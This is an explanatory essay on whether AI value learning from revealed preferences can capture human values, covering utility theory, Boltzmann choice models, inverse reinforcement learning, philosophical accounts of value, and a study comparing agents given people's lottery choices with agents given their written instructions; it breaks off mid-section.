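# Can learning from revealed preferences capture values that are not preferences?

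## Preferences, choices and value learning

Value learning is the study of how an AI system could infer what people value from data about them. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in line with the values of one or more humans. Researchers infer values because "human values" is too vague to program directly. The evidence they use most is people's choices, such as what they buy, which road they drive or which of two answers they pick. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from someone's choices, while a stated preference is a ranking that the person reports in words, ratings or instructions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences of one kind or the other dominate the theory and practice of alignment, and that they represent human values badly.

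In 2015, Nate Soares described the value learning problem as how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, discusses Daniel Dewey's earlier attempt to formalize the idea. Dewey's machine keeps a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns higher numbers to outcomes it ranks higher. The machine gives each candidate a probability and takes the action with the highest average value across the pool, weighted by those probabilities. Sotala objects that this scheme includes no way to tell whether a candidate is correct. The usual answer is that a good candidate fits the person's choices, and economists have spent most of a century working out what such a fit establishes.

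### From choices to a utility function

Economists once explained choice by the pursuit of pleasure. On this view, a person preferred tea to coffee because tea gave her more pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should confine themselves to how people rank their options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further, proposing to define preference through choice and drop mental states from the theory altogether. Most economists did not go that far, and he may later have changed his mind, but the technique stayed in use.

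In its simplest form, the technique counts X as at least as good as Y for someone if she picks X from a set of options that also contains Y. To yield a standard preference ordering, the results must be complete (for any two options, she ranks one above the other or ranks them equal) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. If she starts with A, she will swap it for C, then B, then A again, and end up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, however much she has already paid.

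Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference is the basic test of whether someone's choices can come from such an ordering. If she chooses X when she could have had Y, she must not choose Y on another occasion when X is also available. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, states the axiom for purchases, where prices determine what else the buyer could have had. Suppose tea costs 2 a packet and coffee 1, and a shopper buys three packets of tea and one of coffee for 7. One tea and three coffees would have cost her only 5. The next week the prices swap, and she buys one tea and three coffees, again for 7, when her earlier basket would have cost 5. Each week she passed over a cheaper basket that she chose in the other week. No utility function on which more is better can make both purchases the best she could afford. People sometimes break the axiom for good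 reasons, as when a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a circle of revealed preferences that runs through three or more. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, covers the general case: some continuous, concave and increasing utility function explains a finite record of purchases if and only if the record contains no circle of revealed preferences with a strict step in it. This one check captures everything that the hypothesis of utility maximisation implies about such data. The theorem guarantees only that some function fits, and others will fit too. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without further restrictions a constant utility function fits every possible record, since a consumer who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. So even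 in this simple setting, the analyst has to bring in an assumption about what people want, such as that more is better, before the purchases can reveal anything.

These numbers show only the order of a person's preferences, so 2 and 1 serve as well as 200 and 1. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the gaps between the numbers a meaning by considering choices between lotteries. Their theorem assumes that a person's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, and that it also satisfies continuity and independence. Continuity requires that no outcome be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. Independence requires that two lotteries keep their order when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. A person who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries as if she were maximising the expected value of a utility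 function. For example, she might like tea best and water least, and be indifferent between a certain cup of coffee and a lottery with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of water. If water is assigned 0 and tea 1, coffee must be 0.6. The analyst can choose the two end points freely, as with a temperature scale, but they then determine coffee's place between them. The 0.6 is not an amount of pleasure, because the theorem constructs utility from her preferences instead of deriving her preferences from utility, as the old theory did.

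### Choosing, liking and judging better

None of this mathematics settles what a preference is. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates several things that English speakers mean by the word, and value learning has to reckon with three of them. A waiter who asks Jill whether she would prefer the soup or the salad wants to know which she will choose, and here a preference is a disposition to choose. When Hausman remarks that his mother prefers yellow roses to red ones, he means that she enjoys them more, so the preference is a liking. A politician who prefers one health policy to another need not enjoy either. She judges one to be better, and if her judgment takes in every consideration she thinks relevant, Hausman calls it a total comparative evaluation. (His remaining sense is favouring, as when a hiring rule gives preference to some group, and it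 does not matter here.)

A person can easily order coffee out of habit, enjoy hot chocolate more than anything else on the menu, and judge that tea would be best for her, all things considered. Someone observing her choices would record only the coffee.

Hausman argues that economists treat preferences as total comparative evaluations, even if they sometimes say otherwise, and that these evaluations determine choices unless something goes wrong in the execution. Others follow Samuelson's 1938 reading, on which preferences only summarise patterns of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two good arguments for Hausman's side. First, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student who picks a degree in the mistaken belief that it leads to medicine has not revealed a preference for the career it does lead to. Second, people have preferences about things they never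 get to choose, such as which lottery ticket will win. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2022), rejects Hausman's account and doubts that economics needs an explicit definition of preference at all. He may well be right when the aim is to predict demand for coffee. The designers of a value learner have less freedom to leave preference undefined, because they intend a machine to act on the ranking. If a woman drinks coffee every morning out of habit and against her own judgment, a machine that brings it to her is serving the habit.

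### How a machine learns from choices

Real people are inconsistent, and a single slip is enough to break the weak axiom. Machine learning researchers therefore model choice as a matter of probability. Their most common assumption is the Boltzmann choice model, which makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to the exponential of its expected utility times a constant:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))

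The constant β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73 times in 100, and β is set to 1. Under the model, the odds of tea against coffee equal exp(U(tea) − U(coffee)). The observed odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the utility of tea exceeds that of coffee by about 1. The choices don't determine the utilities themselves, since 10 and 9 would fit as well as 1 and 0. They don't determine β either. The same choices give a difference of 0.5 if β is 2, and a difference of 2 if β is 0.5, because the data determine only the product of β and the utility difference. The designer has to assume a value for β or find other evidence for it, and the problem is much worse when the person's errors may take any form.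 Using the model also means assuming that the odds of tea against coffee would stay at 73 to 27 if the café added a third drink to the menu.

The 27 coffees were mistakes if the formula describes a person who aims at the best option and sometimes misses. But economists reached the same formula through discrete choice models, which add to each option's utility a private random shock that the analyst cannot see. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that, for one common distribution of shocks, choosing the option with the highest total utility produces the same choice probabilities. On this interpretation, the coffees need not have been mistakes, because she wanted coffee more on those 27 mornings. The record of her choices is the same under both interpretations, but a machine that always served tea would be correcting her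 errors under the first and overriding her wishes under the second.

Reward models apply the Boltzmann formula to comparisons. Researchers show people pairs of outputs from an AI system and ask which is better. They then fit a function that scores every output, adjusting it until the differences between scores make the recorded answers as probable as possible under the formula. The score serves as the reward in further training. Developers use this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chat assistants. The mathematics is the same as for purchases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reasonably class these comparisons as stated preferences, since someone who marks one answer as better is reporting a judgment and may never face its consequences.

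Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies this function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and the system searches for the behaviour with the highest total. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives examples of the inverse problem, where the reward is never observed: an analyst with a log of redeemed coupons wants to predict the response to a new offer, or an engineer watching expert pilots fly a helicopter wants a reward function that would reproduce their flying.

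A single step in such a log is hard to interpret without the steps that follow. A driver who turns away from her destination may be heading for a faster road. The Boltzmann model for sequences therefore replaces the utility of an option with Q*(s, a), the greatest total reward expected from taking action a in state s, with later rewards usually counting for less. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(β · Q*(s, a)). As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses, an algorithm of this family must assume some link between reward and behaviour, and most assume that the person acts optimally or deviates from optimal behaviour through a particular kind of noise.

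*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a version of the method that starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates it on the evidence. Suppose one hypothesis about the tea drinker puts the utility difference at 1 and another puts it at 0, with equal starting probabilities and β at 1. After 73 teas and 27 coffees, the first hypothesis is about 59,000 times as probable as the second. But this ratio only compares the two hypotheses, and neither accounts for habit, sleep or the price of coffee. Sotala made the same complaint about Dewey's machine.

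### Three questions in place of one

Whether learning from revealed preferences can capture values that are not preferences depends partly on how "preference" is defined. Read literally, the answer is no, because a method that outputs only a preference ordering cannot deliver a value that is not a preference. But if "preference" means Hausman's total comparative evaluation, the ranking already includes every consideration the person thinks relevant, her moral commitments as well as her tastes, so nothing she cares about is left over. Neither answer rests on any fact about people or machines. Once the definitions are settled, disagreement remains about three separate matters, which can all be illustrated with one customer of a corner shop.

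The first is whether the value is expressible, meaning that some preference ordering over suitably described options represents it. Her loyalty to the shop is expressible if the options record where she bought the tea, but not if they list only the tea. Richer descriptions make more values expressible, but they also make it rarer for anyone to face the same pair of options twice, so each choice is less useful for predicting the next.

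A value can be recovered from choice data when the data, together with stated assumptions, rule out other values that would explain the same choices. If a shopper always uses the corner shop and it is also the cheapest in the district, her receipts fit loyalty and thrift equally well. More receipts of the same kind would not separate the two explanations; that would take receipts from a week when the shop's prices were higher than elsewhere. Econometricians call this problem identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines it as the question of whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations.

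A preference is endorsed when the person would stand by it on reflection. A learner might correctly infer that the customer pays extra to shop at the corner, but the customer might reply that she was being lazy and would rather have saved the money. Philosophers have tried to make the test exact by appealing to "ideally considered" preferences, which are those a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from someone's actual preferences and circumstances.

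A model can predict choices well and still fail on any of the three counts. One trained on the customer's receipts might forecast her shopping almost perfectly from the distance to the shop and the time of day, without representing the loyalty that keeps her going there. The failure would become apparent only if something like a change of owner led her to stop going while the model still predicted her visits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this problem is general, because people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and a learner that has only the preferences lacks what produced them. A sceptic can reply that a learner that also predicted her response to the new owner, and her choices in every other case anyone could devise, would lack nothing worth having. Whether anything would still be missing depends on what a value is, and in particular on whether it is more than a very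 complicated disposition to choose.

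## Whether values reduce to natural facts

The idea that a value is more than a disposition to choose can mean two things. One is that "value" is a basic category in how people understand one another, not one they assemble from beliefs, desires and habits. The other is that values are among the basic parts of reality, and a complete list of the facts of physics, biology and psychology would leave them out. Either claim could be true without the other. People ordinarily treat "up" as a basic direction, though physics explains it by the pull of the earth. Electric charge is basic in physics, but people managed without the concept for most of history.

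The word "value" can refer to what a person values or to what is valuable. A miser values his hoard even if it is worthless. Value learning usually tries to learn what people value, while the best-known philosophical arguments against reducing values to natural facts concern what is valuable. The two are easy to distinguish in theory, but people seem to mix them when they judge each other.

### How people decide what someone values

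A frustrated parent may want both to treat her child fairly and to scream at him, but it would be odd to say that she values screaming. Philosophers usually explain the difference by saying that, on reflection, she approves of fairness but not of screaming. In 2009, Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder tested whether ordinary judgments fit this explanation.

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, reran the test with 54 students, each of whom read one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination, acts on it, and wishes the feeling would stop. In the other, he lives in a very racist culture and believes he ought to favour his own race, but he feels an unwelcome pull towards equality and sometimes acts on it. The students then rated the claim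 that, despite his conscious beliefs, Jim actually values what he is drawn to, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree).

The two Jims have the same psychological structure, so the reflection rule implies that neither values what he feels drawn to. The students mostly denied that the first Jim values discrimination (average rating 6.63), but leaned slightly towards saying that the second values equality (4.41).

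The students also rated whether Jim's "true self", the person he really is deep down, was drawing him that way. Here too they agreed more about equality (4.07) than about discrimination (5.63), while their ratings of his feelings and beliefs hardly differed between the stories. Newman and colleagues infer that people call a motive a value when they think it belongs to the true self, and that they tend to think good motives belong there. The students answered the question about values first, so some may only have been justifying that answer when they rated the true self. A fifth experiment manipulated beliefs about the true self directly, and Newman and colleagues conclude from the whole series that these beliefs cause the difference in judgments about values.

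Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that observers are more likely to see a person's true self in good behaviour than in bad. In their third study, some participants read about a man who felt distaste for homosexual behaviour but had concluded on reflection that it was acceptable. Others read about a man who desired other men but had concluded that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals tended to count the accepting belief as part of the man's true self but not the condemning one, and conservatives did the reverse. Neither a rule that always identifies the true self with reflection nor one that always identifies it with feeling fits these answers.

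Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two of these studies with 803 Americans, after registering their plan in advance. The first study compared changes for the better in someone's character with changes for the worse. Lee and Feldman found the same effect, but it was smaller. On the original forced-choice question, it explained about 20% of the relevant variation in answers, compared with 39% in the original study. The second study tested whether liberals and conservatives each see the true self in changes that fit their politics. This effect explained 35% of the relevant variation, up from 4%, but the size of the increase is hard to interpret because Lee and Feldman changed the rating scale and the political categories. They did not repeat the third study, which bears most directly on conflicts between belief and feeling.

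Knobe and Roedder concluded that moral goodness is part of the ordinary concept of valuing. If so, whether a person values equality depends partly on whether equality is good, and psychological facts alone could not settle the question. In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe argues more generally that moral considerations figure in the basic abilities people use to make sense of the world.

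Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, accepts the finding but rejects the conclusion. He was working from a draft in which the man is called George and also feels guilty when he does what he believes he ought to do. Ought-beliefs and guilt normally go together, so readers have to fill in more of George's psychology to make sense of him. They look for a charitable interpretation, on which he is coherent and drawn to what is good. In the version where George feels pulled towards equality, they take him to be like Huckleberry Finn, who believes that slaves are property but cannot bring himself to turn in a slave he has befriended. On this account, the readers' moral opinions affect which psychological facts they assume, but "values" still refers to a psychological fact. Kauppinen adds that people readily attribute reprehensible values to Hitler, in whose case all the indications agree.

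The ratings of Jim's beliefs count somewhat against Kauppinen. If the students had credited the second Jim with hidden egalitarian beliefs, we would expect them to have said that his beliefs drew him towards equality, and on average they did not. But there were only 54 students, and they may not have counted an unspoken sense that someone is a person as a "belief".

Whichever explanation is right, people attribute values based on someone's behaviour, what they know of that person's beliefs, feelings and wishes, and their own moral opinions. A machine that learned from such attributions would absorb those opinions, and liberal and conservative teachers would give it different accounts of the same man. Learning only from choices would avoid this bias but provide little evidence of Jim's values, because he sometimes acts on his beliefs and sometimes on the pull. Counting the two kinds of act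 would not show which expresses his values.

### Moore's open question

None of this bears on whether values are a basic part of reality. The classic argument that they are comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore considered a definition of "good" in natural terms: to be good is to be something we desire to desire. If this were correct, asking "we desire to desire this, but is it good?" would be as empty as asking whether good things are good. Yet someone who understands every word can sincerely wonder about it. Moore thought the same was true for every other natural property, and he concluded that goodness is a simple property that no natural science studies.

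The standard reply to the open question argument is that scientists discover identities that don't follow from the meanings of words. Someone in 1700 could have known what "water" meant and still have wondered whether water was a compound, even though it was H₂O. An open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they may still refer to the same thing.

Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), thought this comparison fails. The everyday concept of heat was roughly that of whatever melts ice and burns fingers, which left a gap for physics to fill with the motion of molecules. Parfit argued that the concept of a reason has no such gap. A reason is something that counts in favour of an act, and no fact about causes and effects seems to be the same as the fact that something counts in favour of an act. He also argued that some reasons do not depend on what anyone wants. Suppose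 a man has thought calmly about the agony he will suffer next year unless he acts now, and does not care. Parfit found it obvious that the man still has a reason to act. A theory that bases all reasons on desires has to deny this or explain why such a man must have a desire that gives him this reason.

Naturalists can answer that "good" does have a causal role, because what is good for people tends to shape what they come to approve of after long experience. The dispute is then whether the concept involves anything more than that role, and neither side has found an argument that persuades the other.

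Value learning can make some progress without settling whether values reduce to natural facts. Moore and Parfit give no reason to doubt that a miser's attachment to his hoard is an ordinary psychological fact. Their arguments matter once designers want a machine to do what is good, or to judge which of a person's values deserve support. People's choices are then evidence of what is good only insofar as people can recognise it and act on it. In a society at ease with slavery, for example, the masters' choices would give a machine little evidence that slavery was wrong.

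### What people would want if they saw clearly

Dispositional theories identify values with what people would want under suitable conditions. The best-known version is in David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Lewis defines value in three steps, starting with the proposal that to value something is to desire to desire it. This separates valuing from desiring, since an addict who hates his desire for a drug desires the drug without valuing it. Someone can also value what they no longer desire, as when a lapsed pianist wishes she still wanted to practise.

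The second step deals with ignorance. A woman in the city may wish she longed for a farm, but only because she has never pictured the winters. So Lewis counts what people would value under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with a thing, when they imagine as vividly and thoroughly as they can what it would be like. The last step is to say whose responses count. Lewis says "ours", meaning those of the speaker and of people disposed as she is. On this account, something is a value if and only if, under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, we would be disposed to desire to desire it.

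Every term in this definition belongs to psychology, so if the definition is correct, values reduce to natural facts. Lewis accepted that Moore's question still feels open, but replied that a correct analysis need not be obvious. The experiments are a harder problem for him. The second Jim wishes he could stop feeling the pull towards equality, so by Lewis's test he does not value equality, but the students leaned towards saying that he does. A defender could answer that Jim has never properly imagined what discrimination is like for its victims. He might want to feel the pull if he did, in which case equality is a value for him even though he does not value it now.

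In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton proposed a related theory of what is good for a person and illustrated it with a traveller called Lonnie. Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, or that clear fluids would help. Railton asks what a fully informed and rational version of Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want. The answer is clear fluids, because of ordinary facts about Lonnie's body and his wish to feel better.

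A record of Lonnie's orders would show a preference for milk. Both theories concern a person's disposition in a condition they may never be in, while their choices show how they respond in the condition they are in. A learner can get some of the missing evidence by experiment, for example by telling Lonnie about dehydration and seeing what he orders next. It can also study people who already have the relevant experience, such as those who left the city for a farm. Full acquaintance with everything is much harder to achieve. Imagining one life vividly may dull a person's response to another, so that what they end up valuing depends on which life they imagined first.

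### The best interpretation of a person

Interpretationists hold that a person's beliefs and desires are whatever the best interpretation assigns to her. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from those facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis listed constraints on an interpretation. The beliefs and desires it assigns to Karl should make his behaviour reasonable. By the principle of charity, they should also be roughly the ones he ought to have, given the life he has led. What he says should fit with what he believes.

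Kauppinen borrows charity from Donald Davidson, who thought such constraints were more than a method of discovery, because something can have beliefs and desires only if it can be interpreted in this way. Daniel Dennett proposed a more relaxed test, on which something has beliefs and desires if treating it as an agent that has them predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail. He denied that this makes desires fictions. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone but would still miss a real pattern, because they would not see that many different movements and sounds could have placed the same order for shares.

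Dennett's theory of value suits learning from choices better than any other. On his view, a machine that found the most predictive account of someone's behaviour in terms of wants and beliefs would have found what she wants, because there is nothing more to wanting than what that account describes. Anyone who thinks that perfectly predicting a person's every possible choice would capture all her values is taking this view, even if unknowingly.

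The constraints are needed because behaviour alone fits too many interpretations, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved for the case where the observer does not know how rational the person is. The Boltzmann choice model rules out most of these interpretations by assuming that people usually choose what they want, which is a weak form of charity. Lewis's charity is stronger because it needs a standard of what Karl ought to desire, and the experiments with Jim suggest that human interpreters use their own. A machine would also need a standard, and the values it reports would depend partly on the one its designers supply, not only on the choices it observed.

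### What the brain might represent

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that the standard concept of preference treats people as black boxes. His best example comes from American law, which once held that a landowner controlled the space above his land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A machine that had learned only the old preference for unlimited ownership could not have predicted or explained the change. It would have needed the reasons behind the old rule, and a height limit did little to undermine those reasons.

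Sotala therefore looks for values inside the head, using a distinction from reinforcement learning. Reward is what an agent receives now, while the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there on. A hungry man at the door of a good restaurant is in a valuable state, even though he hasn't eaten yet. To learn such values, a brain has to treat some situations as alike, and Sotala suggests that concepts develop partly to do this. He cites a DeepMind system that learned to play *Space Invaders*. How close together it represented two screens depended on how similar their expected rewards were, not only on how alike they looked.

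He defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has been rewarded, so that she comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain would store these values at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that a concept carries. Someone who was assaulted on a particular street may later feel afraid when thinking of walking there, much as a learning algorithm passes a bad outcome's value back to the states that led to it. Affect also changes with need. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they start to want it when deprived of salt, even before tasting it in that state.

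A learner built on this theory would first find out what a person's brain treats as rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and only then derive her preferences over outcomes. Her choices would be useful evidence for the map, as would anything else that showed how she feels about things such as honesty or home. The map could also help constrain the learner's actions. Before rewiring her brain to give her more reward, the learner would check whether she would approve of that given her present values, and stop if she would not.

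Sotala acknowledges that the theory does not yet make new predictions or fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. The most interesting gap concerns wanting and liking, which have distinct neural processes, so a person can crave something without enjoying it. Sotala builds his definition mainly on liking, because wants without liking seem to him closer to compulsions. He may be right, but brain scans could not establish this, because he is judging which of two natural processes deserves to be called valuing. A Moorean could still raise the open question about either process.

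Some alignment researchers suggest that the brain has beliefs about its own values. People say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I tried it and it was dull", which sounds like admitting a mistake about their values. On this view, rewards are evidence about one's values, as thermometer readings are evidence about the weather. Suppose a woman tries a dish called escamoles for the first time, enjoys it, and raises her estimate of how much she values it. She then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers her estimate. Later she realises that any insect would have disgusted her, whatever her values, so she raises her estimate part of the way back.

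Statisticians call that last step explaining away. Suppose her disgust could come from an inborn aversion or from a real objection to the food, and that either would be enough to produce it. Suppose also that each had a probability of one half beforehand. Once she feels disgust, the probability of a real objection rises to two thirds. If she then learns that she has the aversion, it falls back to one half.

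A critic can reply that there was nothing to discover. On this view, people who outgrow a taste have changed, and the deeper value they seem to have held all along is an illusion. Two people with the same history of rewards may also disagree about which rewards to discount. One may be horrified by a blissful life inside a simulator, and another may see nothing wrong with it. Defenders of the view that values can be discovered concede that perhaps no data could settle such a case, but they point out that a useful model can contain quantities that even complete data would not determine exactly. They also concede that the values the brain models may not correspond to anything outside the model. Viewers can similarly track a computer-generated apple on a screen and predict where its spots will be, though there is no apple.

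A machine that learns from choices would then be learning from someone who is herself still learning. Her first order of escamoles may come from curiosity, but a standard Boltzmann model would count it as weak evidence that she likes them. A better model would treat her early choices partly as experiments and give more weight to her choices after she stops experimenting.

The most sceptical position holds that human values are useful descriptions of behaviour, not real objects, much as a group of summits can count as one mountain or three depending on how detailed the map is. Sceptics point to experiments in which circumstances seem to matter more than values. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Psychologists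 have estimated that the correlation between a person's traits and their behaviour on a single new occasion is at most 0.3.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A student who hurries past someone who needs help may value both helping and keeping an appointment, or he may not take in what he sees. People's average conduct over many occasions is also much more predictable than any single act. And although the number of mountains depends on the mapmaker, the height of the ground does not, and a map can get that height wrong. If the sceptics are right anyway, a learner can still summarise someone's choices in the kinds of situation it has observed, but it would have no basis for extending the summary to new kinds. Two summaries could fit the past equally well and disagree about the future, and nothing in the person would make either correct.

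### From what values are to what choices can teach

A machine might be able to learn values even if they don't reduce to natural facts. If they do reduce, data about behaviour might still not be enough to learn them, however much of it there is.

Moore himself held that two things exactly alike in their nature must be equally good. So even if goodness is not a natural property, it follows a pattern in natural properties, and a learner might pick up that pattern without knowing what goodness is. Children learn to call things unfair long before they can define fairness. For this kind of learning to work, the learner must be able to find the pattern, and the people who supply the examples must be right most of the time. Some philosophers deny that a learner can find the pattern for thick concepts such as cruelty. But both conditions could hold whether or not values reduce to natural facts.

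The second inference fails for a simpler reason, which is that a person's choices need not reveal every natural fact about her. A woman's memory of her bank PIN is presumably a state of her brain, and as natural a fact as her height, but a list of everything she has bought with the card would not reveal the number. If Sotala is right, her choices may also fail to reveal some of her values, because those values are stored in feelings about things she has never had occasion to choose.

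| | Choices could reveal it | Choices would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **The value reduces to natural facts** | A liking for tea that shows in what someone orders across many prices and places | Lonnie's interest in clear fluids, while he keeps ordering milk |
| **The value does not reduce** | The badness of agony, if it is a non-natural fact that people recognise and act on | The wrongness of slavery, if it is a non-natural fact, in a society where the masters never doubt the practice |

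Even if a value reduces to natural facts, a person's choices are guaranteed to reveal it only if those facts are the choices themselves. Even Dennett's theory does not make that claim, because the patterns he has in mind include what a person would do in situations that never arise. The data a machine learns from include only the choices she makes in situations she actually faces, in ordinary life or in an experiment.

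## Lottery choices that teach an AI agent better than instructions

A person's choices in the situations she actually faces can still reveal a lot about her, especially when she knows what she wants but describes it badly. For example, most people can decide in seconds between a sure $20 and an even chance of $50, but few could write a rule that predicts their decisions across many such offers. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether an AI agent that gambles on someone's behalf does better with a record of her choices or with her written instructions.

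### Thirteen choices or one prompt

Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online. They excluded six people whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted in text, which left 267. Each subject chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Then, with those choices still in view, the subject wrote a prompt with instructions for an AI agent that would face similar pairs. Finally, the subject chose from 13 new pairs.

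For each subject, Ellis and Huang set up two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One received the first 13 choices and the other received the prompt, and each predicted what the subject would choose in the new pairs. Each subject's bonus came from a randomly drawn lottery that either the subject or one of the agents had picked. The subjects did not know that their later choices would also be used to grade the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices fit their instructions.

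The agent given the choices predicted 74% of the later decisions correctly, compared with 71% for the agent given the prompt. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the subject scored 65%, so the choices added about nine points and the prompt about six. The two agents given information disagreed on a quarter of the questions, and the one given the choices was right in roughly 14 of every 25 disagreements.

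Some choices were much more useful than others. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payout. The hard pairs had closer average payouts and no obvious shortcut. The remaining pairs, which Ellis and Huang call behavioural, tested whether people obey expected utility theory.

For example, suppose a subject first chooses between a certain $30 and an 80% chance of $40, and later between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, an expected utility maximiser takes the certain $30 only if U($30) is greater than 0.8 × U($40). The inequality still holds when both sides are divided by four, so she should also choose the 25% chance of $30. Many people take the certain $30 but then choose the 20% chance of $40. This breaks the independence condition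 in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Economists call such patterns Allais-type behaviour, after Maurice Allais, who described them in 1953.

When the agent saw only two choices from easy pairs, it scored 68%, still below the agent with the prompt. Two choices from either of the other groups were enough to match that agent. Easy pairs probably helped less because nearly everyone answers them the same way, so the answers reveal little about any one person. Further choices helped, but by less and less.

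### Why the prompts fell short

Ellis and Huang also asked Claude to write a prompt for each subject, based on the subject's first 13 choices. Agents given these prompts scored 73%, about the same as agents given the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. Claude used "expected" and "value" far more often, while the subjects favoured "highest" and "chance".

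So a written prompt can be as useful as the choices, and Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble writing one. That seems right, but Claude's prompts were summaries of the choices, so they could not include anything the subjects knew about themselves that the choices did not show. The quality of the summary also mattered. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the results were similar overall, but the prompts it wrote did no better than the subjects' own.

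The results varied widely between people. The agent given choices did better for 46% of subjects, the agent given a prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The advantage of choices was greatest for subjects who often departed from expected utility theory. Subjects could depart from it up to four times in the first round, and each additional departure was associated with a score 4.1 points lower for the prompt agent but only 2.6 points lower for the choice agent. Among subjects with no departures, the agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from the theory have more complicated preferences, and that their choices combine the parts of those preferences without their having to name them.

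The subjects were also poor judges of which agent was more accurate for them. When asked to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those whose agents differed in accuracy picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they believed was at least as accurate as the other, but these beliefs were often wrong. Subjects who picked the prompt agent thought it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate.

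### Later choices as the standard of success

In this experiment, an agent succeeds by predicting the subject's later choices. Suppose a woman thinks she is too timid with money and instructs her agent to take more risks than she does. The agent follows her instructions, but she plays safe as usual in the new lotteries. The experiment counts each mismatch as the agent's error, even though the instructions may be what she would endorse on reflection. Most of the prompts were probably just vague, as the results with Claude's prompts suggest. Still, match rates alone cannot distinguish a poor description of someone from a good description of how she would like to be.

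A value that affected neither round of choices would not show up, because neither agent could gain or lose points by representing it. Most moral values have little bearing on lotteries for money, since the choices affect nobody else and involve no promises. A subject who thought gambling was wrong still had to pick one lottery from each pair. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or a wish to look good makes what they say differ from what they do, and leave those settings to future research.

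Accurate prediction also doesn't show that the agent has identified the subject's preferences. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model to the same choices, assuming that people maximise expected utility with random (Boltzmann) errors. Its accuracy was 75%, about the same as Claude's, but the two made the same prediction only 80% of the time. Their accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one account of the subjects' preferences to the other.

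### How observers recover motives from a few actions

People routinely draw conclusions about each other from far fewer than 13 choices. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain this with a "naive utility calculus", in which observers assume that other people choose the action whose reward most exceeds its drawbacks, then work backwards from the action to the reward. If a man walks past one café to reach another ten minutes away, he presumably expects the second to be enough better to justify the walk. If he stops at the nearer one, he may prefer it or may just want to avoid the walk.

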